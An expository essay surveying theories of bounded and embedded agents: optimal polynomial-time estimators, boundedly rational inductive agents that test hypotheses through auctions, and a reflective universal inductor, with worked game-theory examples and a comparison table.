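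One of Kosoy's results also bears on decisions. If a condition is false but this is hard for fast programs to detect, estimates that assume the condition are still well defined. One could then ask what would follow if a program that actually returns 0 returned 1, which is the sort of question that gave trouble to the agent choosing between $5 and $10. But the theorem applies only if the estimated probability of the condition stays above a certain floor, and for an agent that is almost sure to take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is too low.

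### A standard more than a method

In the discussion under *World-models containing self-models*, the forum participant who suggested replacing the oracle with these estimators added that both are "just analysis tools". The participant expected real algorithms to look more like a program that learns about itself as it learns about everything else. The description seems fair, because showing that an estimator is optimal requires proving that no fast program does better, and such proofs are very hard to find.

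Kosoy's most general existence theorem avoids the obstacle by giving the estimator advice, a short string prepared in advance for each level of difficulty. The advice is the best program within certain limits on length and running time. The theorem also uses a different rule for how the leftover error must shrink. With this advice, every problem has an optimal estimator, but the theorem gives no practical way to find the advice, which may be uncomputable.

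A second theorem needs no extra advice, but it covers only problems for which one can quickly produce practice questions with at least rough answers. Suppose the question is whether the smaller prime factor of a large number ends in 3. Factoring the number is slow, but anyone can multiply two primes they have picked to produce a question whose answer they already know. The estimator produces l⁴ practice questions, tries every program up to l bits long on them, and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. For l = 20, that means 160,000 questions and about two million programs, or more than 300 billion runs before the first real estimate. For the distant digits of π, nobody knows how to produce practice answers without doing the slow calculation.

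Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose that all the questions at each level have the same answer, and that this answer is slow to compute. For any particular level, another program could have the answer built in. An optimal estimator has to match the accuracy of every such program, so it would have to get the answers right itself, which is impossible if no fast program can compute them.

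The larger gap concerns self-reference. Kosoy's definition takes the correct answers as fixed, but when the question is what another user of the estimates will do, the answer can depend on the estimate. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a deterministic estimator P's estimate for that program is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Whatever P's estimate is, its squared error is at least 0.25. A rival estimator can run P, check whether the estimate is below 1/2, and give the right answer every time. The rival is only slightly slower than P, so it is still fast enough to qualify as a competitor under the definition, and P is not optimal for these questions. Reflective oracles and logical inductors can both handle such programs. Optimal estimators answer the objection about omniscience, but they don't explain how equally powerful agents can predict one another, which was the oracle's original purpose.

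### An agent that tests promises

Even a perfect set of estimates doesn't determine what an agent should do. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) start from choices instead. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks one of finitely many options, states how much reward it expects, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't require defining the reward that the other options would have given.

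A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option for each decision and attaches a number to it, the reward it promises. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- in the long run, it doesn't expect more on average than it gets;
- if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent tests it infinitely often by taking its recommendation, and the hypothesis's record on those tests falls without limit.

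The record is the total reward from the tests minus the total the hypothesis promised. So the agent may ignore an attractive promise forever only if it keeps collecting evidence that the promise is false.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure 0.4 or a payment equal to a binary digit of π, with the digit lying further out each time. Such digits seem to be unpredictable with limited computing time, and we assume here that they are, though Oesterheld and colleagues know of no proof. An agent that always takes the 0.4 and expects 0.4 meets the first condition. Now consider a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49. This is always more than the agent expects, so the agent must keep testing it. Each test pays 0.5 on average, 0.01 more than promised, so after 1,000 tests the total surplus is about 10 and still rising. The agent can't go on rejecting this hypothesis,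 and from some point on it must expect at least 0.49. By the first condition it must then also earn at least 0.49 on average, which means choosing the digit at least nine times in ten. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push that share towards 100 per cent.

A hypothesis that promises 0.7 from the digit loses about 0.2 per test, so its record is around −200 after 1,000 tests. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis as long as it still tests it occasionally.

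The same reasoning applies to a repeated choice between $5 and $10. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $10 delivers exactly that whenever the agent tests it, so its record never falls, and the agent eventually takes the $10 almost every time. Because the agent has to test hypotheses, it gets evidence that an agent guided by a logical inductor might never see. For similar reasons, these agents learn to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

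Oesterheld and colleagues also use an example that resembles Matching Pennies. A safe option always pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, picks the safe option, and otherwise pays nothing. A deterministic agent that knew all the consequences of its beliefs would contradict itself. A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this contradiction and learns to choose the safe option, because the risky one pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

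### The auction behind the agent

An ordinary program can meet these conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and expects a reward equal to the bid. It then subtracts the bid from the winner's account and adds the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. So that these hypotheses get another chance, every account also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n for the i-th hypothesis on the list. Each account's allowances add up to infinity over time, while the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

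If the hypotheses take about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs only g(t) steps multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. But g(t) steps alone are not enough, because one of the hypotheses would then be a program that computes the agent's choice, recommends a different option and promises a reward of 1. The agent could never test that hypothesis, because it would have to choose the recommended option, which always differs from the one it actually chooses.

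So this agent is still outside its own set of hypotheses, as Soares's time-limited predictor was. This exclusion does much less harm here, because no hypothesis has to describe the agent, or anything else, correctly. The rewards can come from a world of any complexity.

The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the allowance affects how long they take to apply. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list wins every auction by recommending the sure 0.4 and bidding 0.4, and the better hypothesis about π is tenth. With the allowance above, the tenth account takes about 10¹⁷ rounds to exceed 0.4. Replacing n with its square root reduces this to about 430 rounds, but loosens the limit on how much the agent overestimates its rewards in the early rounds.

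Testing is also dangerous for an agent that is part of its world. The agent will eventually test a hypothesis that recommends jumping into the water and promises a large reward, even if it cannot swim. The theory assumes that another decision always follows and judges each choice only by its immediate reward.

### What two such agents can reach together

When two of these agents play the same game repeatedly, each still tries to do well only in the current round. A player's *maximin* value is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action, whatever the other player does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin values, there are agents of this kind whose long-run play comes as close to it as we like. They also prove that an agent's long-run average is never below its maximin value, provided that its hypotheses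 include some very simple ones.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), defecting guarantees at least 1, so the agents can settle on mutual cooperation. They can also cooperate in 60 per cent of rounds and have only the first player defect in the rest, which gives the first an average of 2.4 and the second 1.2. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare guarantees 0.5. The hunters can hunt stag in every round, or hunt hare in 99 rounds out of 100 and stag in the other, for an average of 0.505 each.

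In the proof, cooperation lasts even though each agent cares only about the current round and would get more by defecting, because neither agent learns what it would get by defecting against a cooperator. The players cooperate most of the time, and each expects, say, 1.5. In a few rounds, one player runs its tests while the other makes the move that hurts the tester most. The tester therefore tries the hypothesis "defect and get 3" only when its opponent is also defecting. It gets 1, so the hypothesis's record drops by 2.

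This proof requires each player's tests to coincide with the other's punishing moves, so the players use shared randomness to decide what kind of round comes next. That amounts to an agreement between them. The theorem shows only that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, not that agents built separately would arrive at such an agreement.

The criterion is looser than Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, a fixed action guarantees nothing, so the first player could win 90 per cent of the rounds forever without either agent violating the criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether play converges to Nash or correlated equilibria. Their theorem implies that it need not in general, so guaranteeing convergence would require some further condition on the agents. The theory also worsens the problem of equilibrium selection, because it allows more outcomes and provides no way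 to choose between them.

### A predictor that its own hypotheses can consult

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team at Google, aims to keep the exact mutual prediction that an oracle provides. The team works on systems in which several agents learn at once. Standard reinforcement learning treats the world as fixed while the agent learns, and this fails when the world contains other learners. The paper presents a version of its theory that uses a reflective oracle and also proposes an alternative to the oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*.

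A reflective oracle answers questions about any machine. The new oracle answers only whether a single predictor, after the bits x, gives the next bit b a probability greater than p. The predictor's hypotheses are machines that can put such questions to the oracle. Each machine writes one bit at a time. Before each bit, it must compute, without the oracle's help, a limit on how many questions it can ask.

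Let λ_M(h) be the probability that machine M's output begins with the bits h. The predictor mixes all the machines,

ρ(h) = Σ w_M λ_M(h),

where the weights w_M can favour short programs, as Solomonoff's do. Its forecast for a bit b after h is ρ(hb)/ρ(h). The definition is circular, because the machines' behaviour depends on the oracle's replies, which depend on ρ, which depends on the machines. The Google team proves that a consistent solution exists.

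No ordinary program can compute this predictor, even to within 0.1. If one could, a second program could use it to write the less likely bit at every step. The predictor's exact probability for that bit would never exceed 0.6, so it would give the first 136 bits a total probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But the second program is one of the predictor's hypotheses. If its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor must give its output at least that much probability, which is a contradiction.

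The new construction differs from the reflective-oracle version in how it treats machines that never answer. Suppose that, given the data so far, a machine that writes 1 next has half the weight, one that writes 0 has a quarter, and one that runs forever without answering has the last quarter. The reflective universal inductor gives 1 a probability of 0.5 and 0 a probability of 0.25, and leaves the remaining 0.25 unassigned. A reflective oracle must divide that quarter between the two bits but can do so in any proportion, so the forecast for 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.75. The Google team considers the new treatment closer to Solomonoff's, but notes that the old one does little harm, since forecasts still converge to the truth in computable worlds.

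However, the new construction has two restrictions. All agents that use the inductor must start from the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. Also, because a machine can make only a limited number of queries before each bit, an agent can plan only a limited number of steps ahead and must rely on the inductor to predict its own behaviour after that.

A short horizon may be enough, because once an agent has learned that it always plans k steps ahead, planning k steps on top of that prediction should be as good as planning 2k steps, and so on. The theorem that makes this precise requires, roughly, that the agent not expect to do much worse after an unusual action than after one it would normally take. The swimmer who expects to sink once in the water violates this condition, and the Google team shows that Solomonoff-style mixtures violate it too. Agents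 whose planning horizon grows without end don't need the condition.

Cole Wyeth, who had no part in this work, described the inductor as halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction. He didn't elaborate, but the definitions suggest one similarity to logical induction: hypotheses in the Google construction look up the forecasts of a single predictor, much as traders consult the market's prices. Otherwise, the inductor is closer to Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle. Its hypotheses describe whole worlds, it updates by Bayes' rule, and it has unlimited time to run them. An agent that uses the inductor can still work out any digit of π before acting, so the objection about omniscience applies in full.

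### Playing against a possible copy

The Google team also describes the equilibrium that agents approach when they predict their own actions, called a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is the best one according to its beliefs, and nothing that actually happens contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may treat a player's own move as evidence about the others' moves. If they treat the moves as independent, play in a repeated game is the same as in some Nash equilibrium. In repeated games where players see every move and know their own payoffs, agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium.

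The team illustrates this with two agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to it being a stranger with a randomly drawn strategy. Let c be the current probability of a copy and q the chance that a stranger cooperates. With the payoffs above, the expected payoff is 2(c + (1 − c)q) for cooperating and 1 + 2(1 − c)q for defecting. Cooperating therefore yields 2c − 1 more than defecting, so the agent cooperates when it thinks a copy is more likely than not.

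Suppose α is 0.1 and 5 per cent of strangers defect for as long as the other player does. Of the remaining 95 per cent, suppose half would cooperate for the first time in round one, a quarter in round two, and so on. The two agents are copies but don't know it, and both start by defecting. Each time their moves match, both agents think it more likely that the other is a copy, because most strangers would soon have cooperated. After three rounds c is about 0.40, and after four it is just over 0.50. Both start cooperating in the fifth round and never stop, because their moves keep matching.

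If α starts below about 0.048, they defect forever, because the evidence can never rule out that the partner is one of the 5 per cent of strangers who behave the same way. Both results are subjective embedded equilibria, and which one occurs depends only on the prior. The Google team bases its case for a large α on its preference for short programs. The same argument would help in the Stag Hunt, since an agent that thinks its partner is more likely than not a copy expects more than 0.5 from hunting stag, whatever strangers do.

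A stricter notion, the *embedded equilibrium*, requires all players to agree on how their strategies depend on one another. When a player considers a move that it never makes, it uses this shared account to work out what the others would do. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. In repeated games, agents that start with the same mixture come close to an embedded equilibrium. This result assumes that the agents plan without limit, which agents using the reflective universal inductor can't do.

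Outside repeated games, the difference between the two kinds of agent partly disappears. An agent that makes no inferences from its own actions can also learn to cooperate if it believes that some mechanism in the world copies its move to the other player. This false belief leads to the same predictions and behaviour. For any deterministic policy, there is a prior that makes an agent stick to it, so almost anything can count as a subjective equilibrium in this broader setting.

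Agents that may be copies thus have a reason to cooperate that the 2015 agents lacked, but some of the old indeterminacy remains in the inductor. Suppose a machine with 60 per cent of the weight writes 1 as its first bit if the inductor gives 1 a probability above one half, and writes 0 otherwise. If it writes 1, the inductor gives 1 a probability of at least 60 per cent, and if it writes 0, the inductor gives 1 a probability of at most 40 per cent. Both outcomes seem consistent, as with the self-confirming machine.

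| Construction | What selects the equilibrium | Logical omniscience | Must the true world be a hypothesis? | Power compared with the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Not covered, since the correct answers are fixed in advance | Avoided | No, but the distribution of questions is given | Smaller, though preparing the advice may be uncomputable |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Nothing; almost any outcome above both maximin values is possible | Avoided | No | Smaller; an ordinary program slightly slower than its hypotheses |
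| Reflective universal inductor | Mostly the shared prior, which can favour cooperation between copies | Remains | Yes | Equal, as with a reflective oracle |
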